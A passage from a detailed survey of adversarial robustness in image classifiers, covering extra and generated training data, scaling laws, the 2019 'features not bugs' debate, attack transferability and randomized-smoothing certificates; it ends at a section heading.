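Extra images can also come with labels for a different task. In *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019) adversarially trained a network on ImageNet images shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, then on CIFAR-10 for only five epochs. Robust accuracy rose from 45.8% to 57.4%, while clean accuracy stayed at about 87%. On CIFAR-100, robust accuracy rose from 24.3% to 33.5%.

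The network did not need to have seen the same kinds of object before, since removing 153 ImageNet classes related to CIFAR-10 lowered a smaller network's score by only about one point. Retraining just the last layer on CIFAR-10 still gave 46.6%, so much of the robustness carried over in the earlier layers. But the pre-training attack had to be untargeted, because pre-training with targeted attacks, or with none, gave little robustness.

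The 11.6-point gain is probably an overestimate. An outside test with 1,000 random restarts on 1,000 images reduced the pre-trained network's score to 52.9%, and the 45.8% baseline was measured with a weaker attack. The short second stage may also have avoided robust overfitting, which would give the pre-trained network an advantage over one trained on CIFAR-10 for the full schedule.

| Study | Extra images | Test attack | Robust accuracy before | Robust accuracy after |
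|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon and colleagues | 500,000 Tiny Images | Strongest of several | 55.4% | 62.5% |
| Uesato and colleagues, 34 layers | 200,000 Tiny Images | 20-step | 57.1% | 62.2% |
| Uesato and colleagues, 34 layers | 200,000 Tiny Images | MultiTargeted | 52.6% | 53.4% |
| Uesato and colleagues, 106 layers | 200,000 Tiny Images | MultiTargeted | 52.6% | 56.3% |
| Zhai and colleagues, 10,000 labels | 40,000 from CIFAR-10, labels hidden | 7-step PGD | 37.5% | 42.5% |
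| Hendrycks and colleagues | ImageNet, shrunk | 20-step PGD | 45.8% | 57.4% |

### Generated images and scaling laws

From 2021, researchers replaced collected photographs with images from generative models, which can produce as many as the training budget allows. The usual generator is a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture by removing the noise in steps. By 2023, CIFAR-10 training sets contained up to 50 million generated images, and Zekai Wang and colleagues had reached 70.7% robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

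Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked how far this could go. They trained wide networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million weights, on sets of 5 million to 100 million generated images. They varied image quality through the choice of generator and its number of steps, and measured it by FID, a statistical distance between generated and real images that is zero when the two match. They then fitted formulas for the test loss. One of them is

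$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and A, α, B, β and E are fitted constants. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the training set grows. E remains however large both become. B and E also depend on image quality. At an FID of 1.76, close to the best generator's, the fitted E was 0.56, and for perfect images it was 0.48.

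The fit also gives the best way to divide computation between a larger network and more training images. With good images, both should grow at about the same rate, so a hundred times the computation calls for roughly ten times as many weights and ten times as many images. With poor images, more of the computation should go to the network. By this standard, the 2023 record-holder was too large for its training set. With the same amount of training computation, a network with 79 million weights instead of 267 million, trained on more images, scored 71.6%. With more computation, Bartoldson and colleagues then reached 73.7%, with 93.7% clean accuracy. They trained that network on 300 million different generated images, mixed with one real image for every seven generated. Another network, trained without any real images, reached 71.7%.

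The training loss was still TRADES. The 2019 TRADES network scored 52.6% under MultiTargeted, so robust accuracy under strong attacks has risen by about 21 points with a similar loss. Generated data, larger networks and weight averaging all contributed, but their individual effects can't be separated exactly because they changed together.

Scale alone is unlikely to make networks fully resistant to adversarial inputs. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that matching human accuracy would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, even with unlimited perfect images. That is hundreds of millions of times the computation used for their best network, and would take 25,000 of the leading graphics processors of 2024 some 3,000 years. Their curve levels off near 90% accuracy. An extrapolation over so many orders of magnitude is very uncertain, and it covers only one family of networks and one training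 method. A better algorithm could change the estimate, and they recommend looking for one.

### Can people classify the attacked images?

A ceiling of 90% might reflect a flaw in the formula, or some attacked images might no longer show their original class. Bartoldson and colleagues had three team members and the language model GPT-4 classify the 2,629 test images that their best network misclassified under AutoAttack. The three people were right on about 64% of the attacked images, on average, and did about 25 percentage points better on the unaltered versions. Assuming they would have classified the other 7,371 images correctly, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.5%, close to the predicted ceiling.

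The team counted an image as valid if two of the four classifiers got it right, or if one person got it right with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of those, most of the people made the same mistake as the network, usually because the attack had produced a recognisable object of the wrong class. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy would be 79.5% and the people's about 96.5%.

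The test used only three people, all from the research team, and they looked only at images that had fooled the network. People might also misclassify some of the other 7,371, which would put human accuracy below 90.5%. Still, the test casts doubt on the assumption that a change of 8/255 never alters the true class. It also complicates the argument of Yang and colleagues, who measured the distance between existing photographs of different classes, because an attacked image can look like a horse to people without being near any horse in the dataset.

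Robust networks can share some errors with people without seeing images as people do. Reznik and colleagues generated 1,008 images on which pairs of robust ImageNet models disagreed and asked 60 people to choose between the two answers. On images designed to make a given model disagree with another, that model agreed with people about half the time, which is no better than chance. Because those images were selected to expose that model's errors, a fairer test is to compare people with 17 other robust models on the whole set. Those models agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

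### The highest scores up to July 2026

The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's July 2026 comparison, with 75.3% at 8/255, is Bartoldson and colleagues' best network with an addition that uses no new data or further training. The addition, *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024), calculates the mean and standard deviation of each channel (one of the grids of numbers inside a layer) over the training set. Just before each activation function, it replaces every value within a chosen number of standard deviations of its channel's mean with the mean itself. If the mean is 2, the standard deviation 1 and the threshold 0.25 standard deviations, 2.1 becomes 2 and 2.4 is unchanged. Values near the mean are common and carry little information, so removing the variation among them hardly affects clean images but leaves an attacker less variation to exploit.

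The sequence of CIFAR-10 results shows some of the recent gains separately. All scores are under AutoAttack. ShengYun Peng and colleagues produced the redesigned network.

| Change | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Record of 2023, with generated images | 93.3% | 70.7% |
| Redesigned network | 93.3% | 71.1% |
| Smaller network and more images, same training cost as the 2023 record | 93.1% | 71.6% |
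| Larger network and more images | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| The same network with MeanSparse | 93.6% | 75.3% |

MeanSparse raised a Swin-L transformer's robust accuracy on ImageNet from 59.6% to 62.1% against perturbations of up to 4/255, while its clean accuracy stayed at 78.9%. The 62.1% was the highest robust accuracy on RobustBench for ImageNet when Amini and colleagues published MeanSparse in 2024.

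The gains from MeanSparse are less certain than those from data and network size. Small changes to a value within the flattened range have no effect, so the gradient is zero. Amini and colleagues acknowledge that the method masks gradients, which means AutoAttack may miss some attacks that would succeed. In their tests, however, MeanSparse also improved robustness against black-box attacks. An attack designed for the method lowered accuracy slightly but left it well above the original network's.

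## Predictive patterns that small changes can reverse

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) traced part of the problem to the training data. Photographs contain patterns that people do not notice but that predict the label well, even on new images. Ordinary training optimizes only for accuracy, so a network learns these patterns along with visible features such as ears and tails, and an attacker can reverse the patterns with a small change to the image. Many researchers had instead treated adversarial examples as flaws in the model, caused by overfitting or by the geometry of high-dimensional spaces.

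### Useful, robust and non-robust features

For two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one over the data. A measure of how furry an image looks would be one. A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ > 0, if it agrees with the label on average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\,y\cdot f(x)\,\big]\ge\rho$$

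It is γ-robustly useful, for some γ > 0, if it still agrees after the attacker has made the worst change δ in the allowed set Δ:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma$$

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but fails the second even for γ = 0. Under attack, its average agreement with the label is negative, so it points to the wrong class.

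Linear features show how a small change can reverse a predictive pattern. If f(x) = w·x, an attacker with an ℓ2 budget of ε can lower the feature's agreement with the label, y·f(x), by ε times the length of w. If two features each have an average agreement of 0.4 and the budget is 0.25, one with weights of length 1 keeps an agreement of 0.15 under attack, while one with weights of length 4 falls to −0.6. Nothing in ordinary training favors the first. In the artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues, whose team overlaps with this one, the many weak features are of the second kind.

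Ilyas and colleagues treat a deep network's features as the values in its last hidden layer, which the output layer weights and adds up.

### Images rebuilt from a robust network's features

If fragile patterns in the data make networks vulnerable, then ordinary training on images without those patterns should produce a robust network. Nobody can list the patterns and delete them, so Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network as a filter:

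1. Train a network adversarially on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Let g(x) be the values in its last hidden layer for an image x.
2. For each training image x with label y, pick another training image at random, whatever its class.
3. Alter this second image over 1,000 gradient steps to bring its hidden values as close as possible to those of x. In symbols, find the image x_r that minimises ‖g(x_r) − g(x)‖₂.
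4. Store the result with the label y.
5. Train a new network on the stored images in the ordinary way.

Suppose x shows a cat and the starting image shows a truck. The gradient steps add the patterns that the robust network uses to recognise the cat, while other patterns from the truck image remain. Because the starting images for cats come from every class, the leftover patterns carry no information about the label. This assumes that the gradient steps do not also add fragile cat patterns.

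As a control, the team repeated the procedure with an ordinary network as the filter. They also tried starting from random noise. The results below are for the normal CIFAR-10 test set.

| Training images | Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 budget 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ordinary | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Original | Adversarial | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
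| Rebuilt with robust network | Ordinary | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Rebuilt with robust network, from noise | Ordinary | 84.10% | 48.27% | 29.40% |
| Rebuilt with ordinary network | Ordinary | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Changing only the images therefore raised robust accuracy at the smaller budget from about 4% to 48%. Attacks of up to 2,500 PGD steps and an attack with a different loss lowered accuracy by no more than two points. New networks of other designs gave similar results, so the rebuilt images did not simply encode the first network's weights.

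The result still fell far short of adversarial training. Under attack, the new network correctly classified 77.3% of rebuilt training images, 62.5% of rebuilt test images and 48.3% of normal test images. About half of the 29-point drop was an ordinary failure to generalise, and the rest came from differences between rebuilt images and real photographs. The procedure also cannot replace adversarial training, because it needs an adversarially trained network to begin with.

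MIT Technology Review reported that attackers could manipulate the new model only 50% of the time, compared with 95% for an ordinary one. Those figures hold for the smaller budget if every error counts as a successful attack. At the larger budget, the error rates were 78% for the new model and 100% for the ordinary one. The article did not mention that adversarial training reduced the error rate to 18% at the smaller budget and 29% at the larger.

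### Learning from the attacker's labels

The second experiment tested whether fragile patterns are enough to classify ordinary photographs:

1. Train an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
2. Choose a wrong target class for each training image, either at random or by a fixed rule that always picks the next class in the list.
3. Run 100 steps of PGD, within an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, to make the network assign the target class.
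4. Store the altered image with the target class as its label.
5. Train a new network on the stored images and test it on unaltered images with their true labels.

To a person, almost every label in the new training set is wrong, except that a random target occasionally matches the true class. Under the fixed rule, every image labelled "deer" shows a cat. Yet the new network classified 63.3% of normal test images correctly with random targets and 43.7% with fixed targets, compared with 10% for guessing. On a simplified ImageNet with nine broad classes, the figures were 87.9% and 64.4%. The attack must therefore have added patterns that also occur in real photographs of the target class.

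The fixed rule is the stricter test, because the visible content consistently points to the wrong answer. A network that learned from visible shapes would call every real cat a deer. To measure this, the researchers shifted the test labels in the same way, and only 16.2% of the network's answers matched the shifted labels. When they computed the perturbations on a robust network instead, the new network's answers matched 5.8% of the true labels and 65.5% of the shifted ones. These perturbations had evidently added little that was useful for classification, so the new network learned from the visible shapes.

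MIT Technology Review overstated these results when it wrote that the new network identified all the actual cat images correctly. The article also said that the patterns attackers exploit do not generalise to other contexts, but the experiment indicates that they do generalise to new photographs from the same dataset, which is why ordinary training keeps them.

### Why a fragile feature attracts so much weight

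Ilyas and colleagues also analysed a task with two Gaussian classes that have means μ and −μ and the same variances. The best ordinary classifier weights each input variable by its mean divided by its variance. Suppose one variable has mean 1 and variance 1, and another has mean 0.1 and variance 0.01. Each mean is one standard deviation from zero, so the two variables are equally informative. But the second gets a weight of 10 and the first a weight of 1, and an attacker needs to move the second by only 0.2 to shift it from one class's mean to the other's.

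The classifier measures distance relative to the spread of the data, whereas the attacker's budget measures plain Euclidean distance. The vulnerability comes from this mismatch. For small budgets, the researchers proved (for a slightly relaxed version of the problem) that robust training learns the true means but replaces each variance σ² with

$$\sigma_r^2=\tfrac12\sigma^2+\tfrac1\lambda+\sqrt{\tfrac1\lambda\sigma^2+\tfrac14\sigma^4}$$

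where λ falls as the budget grows. With λ = 10, the variance of 1 becomes 1.19 and the variance of 0.01 becomes 0.137. The weights change from 1 and 10 to 0.84 and 0.73. Robust training acts as if the fragile input were much noisier than it is, and so relies on it less.

It also turns the classifier's gradient towards the line joining the two class means, shrinking the angle between them from 79 to 35 degrees in this example. The same effect may help explain why, as Tsipras and colleagues had observed, the gradients of robust image classifiers look more like recognisable objects.

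### The debate of August 2019

In August 2019 the online journal Distill published a set of comments on the paper, and the original team replied to each in *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019). They distinguished two possible kinds of adversarial input. The first exploits a network's reaction to directions that have nothing to do with the classes, a fault that better training might remove. The second reverses patterns that the network needs for its accuracy. Their experiments showed that the second kind exists, but they had not meant to rule out the first.

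**Leakage of robust features.** Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, suspected that the perturbations also contained faint traces of visible patterns. For example, a robust feature might equal 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attacker might be able to change it by 0.1. Random labels reduce the feature's agreement with the label to zero, but the attack then moves it 0.1 towards each label, and a network can learn from that small signal. Goh trained a linear classifier on ten provably robust features. It scored 23.5% on the test set after training on the random-target images, so robust features explain some of the 63.3%. After training on the fixed-target images, it scored 6.8%, which is below chance. Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had designed the fixed rule to prevent this leakage. Under that rule, the robust feature starts out in full agreement with the original class, and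 a change of 0.1 cannot reverse it.

In a second comment, *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019), Goh noted a weakness in the definition. Adding a useless, fragile pattern to a useful, robust one produces a feature that counts as useful and non-robust. Engstrom and colleagues accepted this but pointed out that such mixtures cannot explain the fixed-target result, because the attack would reverse only the useless part and the new network would associate the useful part with the wrong class.

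**Adversarial examples that are only bugs.** Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built attacks that fool one network and no other. He trained ten further networks from different random starting weights and minimised

$$L(f,x',t)+\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}L(f_i,x',y)$$

where x′ is the altered image. The first term pushes the attacked network f towards the target class t, while the second keeps the other ten networks on the true class y. He then repeated the fixed-target experiment with these images.

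| Attack | Budget | Attacks that also fooled a new network | Accuracy after training, true labels | Accuracy after training, shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD | ℓ2, 2.5 | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's | ℓ2, 2.5 | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

His attacks worked on the original network at least 98.6% of the time, but a new network learned almost nothing about the true classes from them, so they are bugs in the sense of the first world. The first row also weakens one of the original claims. With ordinary PGD in ℓ∞, the new network relied more on the visible shapes than on the fragile patterns, so which of the two a network relies on more depends on the details of the attack.

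Nakkiran also constructed a task that has no fragile patterns. Every image is all black or all white, apart from slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple classifier can resist changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. But when he trained a network until it had memorised 99.9% of 10,000 images, including the wrong labels, a change of 0.01 per pixel flipped its answer on almost every test image. The same network was robust after a single pass through the data. Engstrom and colleagues welcomed both results but replied that fixing such bugs would not remove the other adversarial examples, those that come from fragile patterns.

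His comment adds a practical warning that correctly labelled training images could mislead a network if someone altered every image slightly towards the next class. By symmetry with the original experiment, a network trained on these images should give 43.7% of ordinary test images the label of the preceding class, for instance labelling deer as cats.

**Learning from wrong labels.** Wallace (2019) showed in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* that a network can learn from wrong labels even without perturbations. He trained a network on CIFAR-10 for only two epochs, used it to label the training images, and kept only the 18,768 it got wrong. A new network trained on just those images and their wrong labels scored 49.7% on the normal test set. In another experiment, a network trained on MNIST labelled pictures of clothing as digits, and a second network trained only on those pictures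 and labels recognised 91% of real digits. Wallace concluded that the fixed-target experiment is a form of distillation, in which one network passes on what it has learned to another through its outputs.

Engstrom and colleagues agreed, provided that the early network passes features to the new one. If the early network associates green backgrounds with frogs, it will label a horse on grass "frog", and the new network will learn a rule that helps with real frogs. They added that the labels on Nakkiran's images also match a trained network's outputs, yet a network trained on those images learns nothing useful. Matching labels are therefore not enough, and the altered images must contain something that also helps a network classify real ones.

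Dan Hendrycks and Justin Gilmer argued that this notion of robustness was too narrow. In their view, small pixel changes are a special case of a wider problem, which is that networks rely on many kinds of superficial regularities and fail when any of these change. A network can learn to classify photographs that have been filtered to leave only fine detail, even though they look plain grey to people. Adversarial training can also make a network worse at handling fog or low contrast. The original team fully agreed that models should resist many more kinds of change, and saw the filtered images as further support for its own view.

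### How common each kind is

Nakkiran's attacks show that bugs exist but not how often an ordinary attack uses them. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, estimated the frequency on CIFAR-10. They trained four more networks the same way as the attacked one and measured how far each adversarial example shifted their average output, relative to the usual difference in output between real images of the two classes. A score near 1 means the example shifts the other networks' output about as much as a real change of class would, while a score near 0 indicates a bug in the attacked network alone.

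Against an ordinary network, 64% of successful attacks scored below 0.1 at an ℓ∞ budget of 1/255. The share fell to 40% at 3/255, 15% at 5/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. Exploiting bugs thus seems to take smaller changes, while almost every attack at the usual budget of 8/255 exploits something the networks share. Against an adversarially trained network, 37% of successful attacks scored below 0.1 at 8/255, and the share did not fall to 4% until the budget reached 32/255.

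Ordinary PGD examples kept the attacker's label 95% of the time after flips, crops and small rotations, while examples made by Nakkiran's method returned to the correct label 86% of the time.

Crawford and colleagues found that bugs sit in sharp dips of the loss. They therefore tried sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that looks for weights where small changes barely raise the loss. Against attacks of size 1/255, it raised robust accuracy from 66.5% to 79.1% and cut the share of low-scoring attacks from 64% to 28%. It did not help at 8/255, as one would expect if nearly all attacks of that size exploit predictive patterns.

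The measure would count an attack on a flaw shared by all five networks as the use of a real pattern, and networks of the same design, trained on the same images, may have some flaws in common. One possible source of such flaws is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons, so the features overlap. If 100 unrelated features each overlap with "cat" by 0.1, an attacker who moves each of them by 0.05 raises the network's reading of "cat" by 0.5, although nothing in the image resembles a cat. In toy networks, adversarial vulnerability appears together with superposition. Adversarial examples of this kind would be very common, but they would still be bugs, because the overlap is in the network rather than the photographs.

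### Why the rebuilt images fall short

Crawford and colleagues also repeated the 2019 experiments. On relabelled images, their networks scored 62.0% with random targets and 33.4% with fixed ones, broadly confirming the original results. On images rebuilt with a robust network, ordinary training gave 84.5% clean accuracy, with robust accuracy of 42.2% at an ℓ∞ budget of 3/255 but only 2.0% at 8/255. Adversarial training gave robust accuracy of 83.2% and 61.6% at the same two budgets.

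The 2.0% is consistent with the 48.20% of 2019 because the attacks differ greatly in size. Measured in ℓ2, a change of 8/255 to every pixel value is about seven times the original budget of 0.25. The 2.0% does show that the rebuilt data provides robustness only to small changes.

Crawford and colleagues found that the network trained on rebuilt images lacked robustness because it had gone back to fragile features, even though those images came from a robust network. The other possible explanation was that ordinary training leaves a network open to bugs even when its data contain only robust patterns. But at 8/255, only about 10% of successful attacks on the network had scores below 0.1. When the team then used this network as the filter for a second round of rebuilding, the new images looked like their random starting images, much as they do when the filter is an ordinary network.

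Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) help to explain this in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*. They proposed that many fragile patterns are small pieces of visible ones, such as a cat's whiskers, rather than unrelated quirks of the dataset. They trained networks on the relabelled images, in which only fragile patterns were useful, and tested them on test images rebuilt with robust networks. If the two kinds of pattern were independent, accuracy should have been no better than chance. With random targets, it was 21% to 23% on CIFAR-10, where chance is 10%. With fixed targets, which rule out leakage, it was only 11% to 14% on CIFAR-10 but 22% to 24% on nine-class ImageNet, where chance is 11%.

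This test has become harder to interpret, because findings from 2026 suggest that rebuilt images contain fragile patterns of their own. Either way, when a fragile part of a visible pattern already predicts the label, a dataset cannot force a network to use the whole pattern, but adversarial training can, because it attacks whatever the network is using at the time.

### Why attacks transfer between networks

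If two networks learn the same fragile patterns from similar data, an attack that reverses those patterns will fool both. Ilyas and colleagues tested this explanation by training five network designs on the fixed-target images, which they had made with a ResNet-50. The designs that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples. Nakkiran's images fit the same trend, since other networks don't learn from them and aren't fooled by them.

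The account of Springer and colleagues also implies that attacks made on robust networks should transfer better, because they have to alter larger, more visible patterns that other networks are likely to use too. Springer and colleagues found that they did, both with and without a chosen target class. Awad and colleagues reported the same in 2025, contrary to the CIFAR-10 results of 2017.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) found in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* that adversarial examples transferred well between different network designs trained on labels, but poorly between networks trained by different methods, even when the design was the same. They compared ordinary training on labelled images with three methods that learn without labels: contrastive learning, which matches differently cropped or coloured versions of the same image; masked modelling, which fills in hidden patches;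 and diffusion models, which remove noise.

The team also trained each method on images rebuilt with an ordinary classifier, which should contain mainly the patterns that such a classifier uses. They added a linear classifier on top and divided its accuracy by the accuracy achieved after training on real photographs. On CIFAR-10, the lowest of the four ratios was 0.31, compared with 0.79 for images rebuilt with a robust network. Li and colleagues concluded that fragile patterns are shortcuts, useful for one way of learning, rather than real features, and compared these patterns to the planted trigger in a backdoor attack.

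Whether the 2023 results refute the 2019 paper depends on what "real" means. Ilyas and colleagues claimed only that fragile patterns predict labels, and these patterns do help to classify ordinary test photographs, which a planted trigger would not. The results do count against the stronger idea that the patterns are a general property of photographs that any good vision system would pick up.

### Robust networks and human perception

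If adversarial training removes patterns that people cannot see, robust networks might respond to images more as people do. Some evidence supports this. According to Reznik and colleagues, several studies have found that images designed to change a robust network's internal values or outputs also change how people respond and how neurons fire in the visual cortex of monkeys. When earlier researchers made images on which a robust and an ordinary network disagreed, people tended to agree with the robust one.

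Robust networks are also better at style transfer, which redraws a photograph in the manner of a painting. An older network called VGG does this well despite being easy to fool, which seemed to count against a link with robustness. Engstrom and colleagues measured how far small input changes could move each layer's output and found that VGG's first few layers, which style transfer relies on, are almost as stable as those of a robust network.

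However, the robust ImageNet models that Reznik and colleagues tested matched people's choices only about half the time on images designed to target them, whereas the majority choice of the other participants predicted a person's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The models did no better on images that all ten viewers classified the same way, or when people said they were certain.

The selection of images did not make this result inevitable. In a simulation where people's choices followed one model's probabilities, that model matched 85.5% to 87.9% of the choices, even on images designed to target it. Among 17 other robust models, those with higher robust accuracy showed no sign of agreeing more closely with people. Adversarial training holds a network's answers steady only in a small region around each training photograph. The generator used for the test images could produce images far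 outside those regions, where people still mostly agreed with one another.

Relying on patterns that people cannot see can help protect a face classifier against model inversion, in which an attacker with access to the classifier reconstructs recognisable faces of people in its training data. Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026), in *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy*, reversed adversarial training to make a classifier rely on fragile features. The share of reconstructions that a separate network could match to the right person fell from 84% to 6.5%, but the classifier became easier to fool with adversarial examples.

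## Certifying predictions by adding random noise

Robust accuracy measured by an attack is only an upper limit on the true value. A certificate instead proves that no change to a given image within a stated distance alters the prediction. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that have both a correct prediction and such a proof. In 2019, randomized smoothing was the only certified defence shown to work on full-size ImageNet photographs.

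The method builds a new classifier g around an existing network f, the base classifier. It makes many copies of the image x, adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value in each copy, runs f on all of them, and returns the most common answer. In symbols,

$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\ \Pr\big[f(x+\sigma z)=c\big]$$

where z is standard normal noise. The noise is far larger than the changes it protects against. With σ = 0.5, the noise on an ImageNet photograph of 150,528 values has a Euclidean length of about 194, while the changes that the method can rule out have a length of around 1.

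### The certified radius

Let p_A be the probability that f gives a noisy copy the most common class, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that g gives the same answer for every change with an ℓ2 norm below

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, which converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 it gives 2.33 and −2.33, so with σ = 0.5 the radius is 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16. For closer probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the radius drops to 0.42. The theorem holds for any design, size or training of f.

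A radius of 1 covers an attack that changes one pixel value from black to white, 100 values by 25 levels each (out of 255), or 1,000 values by 8 levels each.

### Why the theorem holds

Suppose there are only two classes. If an attacker shifts the image by δ, all its noisy copies shift by δ too, and g's prediction changes only if f no longer assigns most of the shifted copies to the original top class. The proof uses only one fact about f, which is the share p_A of the original noisy copies that f assigns to the top class. It therefore considers the worst case, in which f has this share but assigns the fewest possible shifted copies to that class.

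Such an f gives the top class to points that are much likelier in the original cloud than in the shifted one. For two Gaussian clouds with the same spread, the ratio of the two likelihoods depends only on a point's position along the direction of δ. The worst f therefore has a flat boundary at right angles to δ. (This is an application of the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about statistical tests.) With this f, the top class's share after the shift is

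$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\Big)$$

In the example above, the share of votes falls from 99% to 91% for a change of length 0.5, to 63% for length 1, and to 50% for length 1.16. For any other f, the share is at least as high.

The same argument shows that the bound is tight. A base classifier with that flat boundary has exactly the observed probabilities, and its smoothed version's prediction changes just beyond R, so the probabilities alone cannot guarantee a larger radius.

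A particular network may still be much more robust than its certificate indicates. Cohen and colleagues give an extreme example in which the input is a single number, the noise has σ = 1, and f returns "B" between −0.61 and 0.61 and "A" everywhere else. At zero, "A" wins 54% of the votes, so the certified radius is only 0.1. Yet the true radius is infinite, because "A" wins at every other point too. The "B" interval holds the most noise when the input is zero, and even then it holds only 46%.

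### The earlier bound from differential privacy

Researchers had already tried noise as a defence without proving anything about it. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2018) gave the first guarantee. Differential privacy adds randomness to a database query so that changing one record barely changes the distribution of answers. Lecuyer and colleagues treated the image as a database and its pixels as records. If small changes to the pixels barely change the distribution of a network's outputs, they cannot change its average scores much either.

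Their condition has two privacy parameters, called a and b here, which are smaller when the noise is larger. The prediction is safe if the top class's average score exceeds

$$e^{2a}\cdot(\text{runner-up's average score})+(1+e^{a})\,b$$

The top class needs an average score above 0.68 when a = 0.5, b = 0.05 and the runner-up scores 0.2. The system, PixelDP, could add its noise to the image or to a later layer. It was the first certified defence to work with a large ImageNet network.

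The guarantee was valid but loose. For σ = 0.5 and probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, it gives a radius of about 0.28, about a quarter of the 1.16 that Cohen and colleagues proved. Another group had narrowed the gap in 2018 using information theory. *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (2025) still rates the worst-case analysis of 2019 as the best performing of these approaches.

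### Estimating the probabilities

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a deep network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it from samples:

1. Run f on 100 noisy copies and take the most common class as the candidate.
2. Run f on 100,000 fresh copies and count the votes for the candidate.
3. Compute a lower confidence limit on p_A, chosen so that it exceeds the true value with a probability of at most 0.1%.
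4. If the limit is above ½, return the candidate and the radius σΦ⁻¹(limit). Otherwise abstain.

The second step needs fresh copies because the winning class may have won the first vote partly by luck, and reusing the same copies would overestimate its share. The procedure assumes that all the other votes go to a single runner-up, which makes its radius formula simpler than the theorem's.

If 99,000 of the 100,000 copies get the candidate class, the confidence limit is about 98.9% and the certified radius is 1.145, slightly less than 1.16. The loss is greater when the vote is nearly unanimous. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, the true share could be a little below 100%, so the limit is 0.001 to the power 1/100,000, or 0.99993, which caps the radius at 3.81σ. The cap is 2.46σ with 1,000 copies and 4.35σ with a million, so extra copies soon add little.

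Certifying one image on a single graphics processor took 15 seconds for CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds for ImageNet. Cohen and colleagues therefore certified only 500 of the 50,000 images in the ImageNet validation set, since certifying all of them would have taken about two months. With 500 images, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about two percentage points.

Making a prediction without computing its radius is much faster, and took 0.15 seconds per ImageNet image with 100 copies. The procedure abstains if the vote is too close to identify the winner with confidence, which happened on 12% of images with 100 copies and on 1% with 10,000. With 100 copies, it abstained mostly on images that g would have misclassified anyway, so using 10,000 raised accuracy only from 65% to 69%. An attacker can make the system abstain without violating the certificate, because a change slightly smaller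 than R can bring the vote close to a tie.

### The choice of noise level

An ordinary network rarely sees anything like these noisy images in training and may classify them badly. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained each base classifier on images with the same amount of noise that they later used for voting. On CIFAR-10, their networks had the following certified accuracy at each ℓ2 radius:

| Noise σ | Clean accuracy | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
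|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 83% | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 77% | 61% | 42% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 66% | 55% | 43% | 32% | 22% | 8% |
| 1.00 | 47% | 41% | 34% | 28% | 22% | 14% |

The zeros come from the cap on the radius, which is 0.95 for σ = 0.25. More noise raises the cap but destroys detail that the network needs. The noise required to certify even 14% of images at a radius of 1.5 reduced clean accuracy to 47%.

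On ImageNet, the best network for a radius of 0.5 had 49% certified accuracy and 67% clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, smoothing with a 110-layer base network certified more images at every radius than the strongest deterministic method in the comparison, which proves bounds on a network's outputs without sampling. With the same small network as that method, smoothing certified more images at all but the smallest radii.

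### Adversarial training of the smoothed classifier

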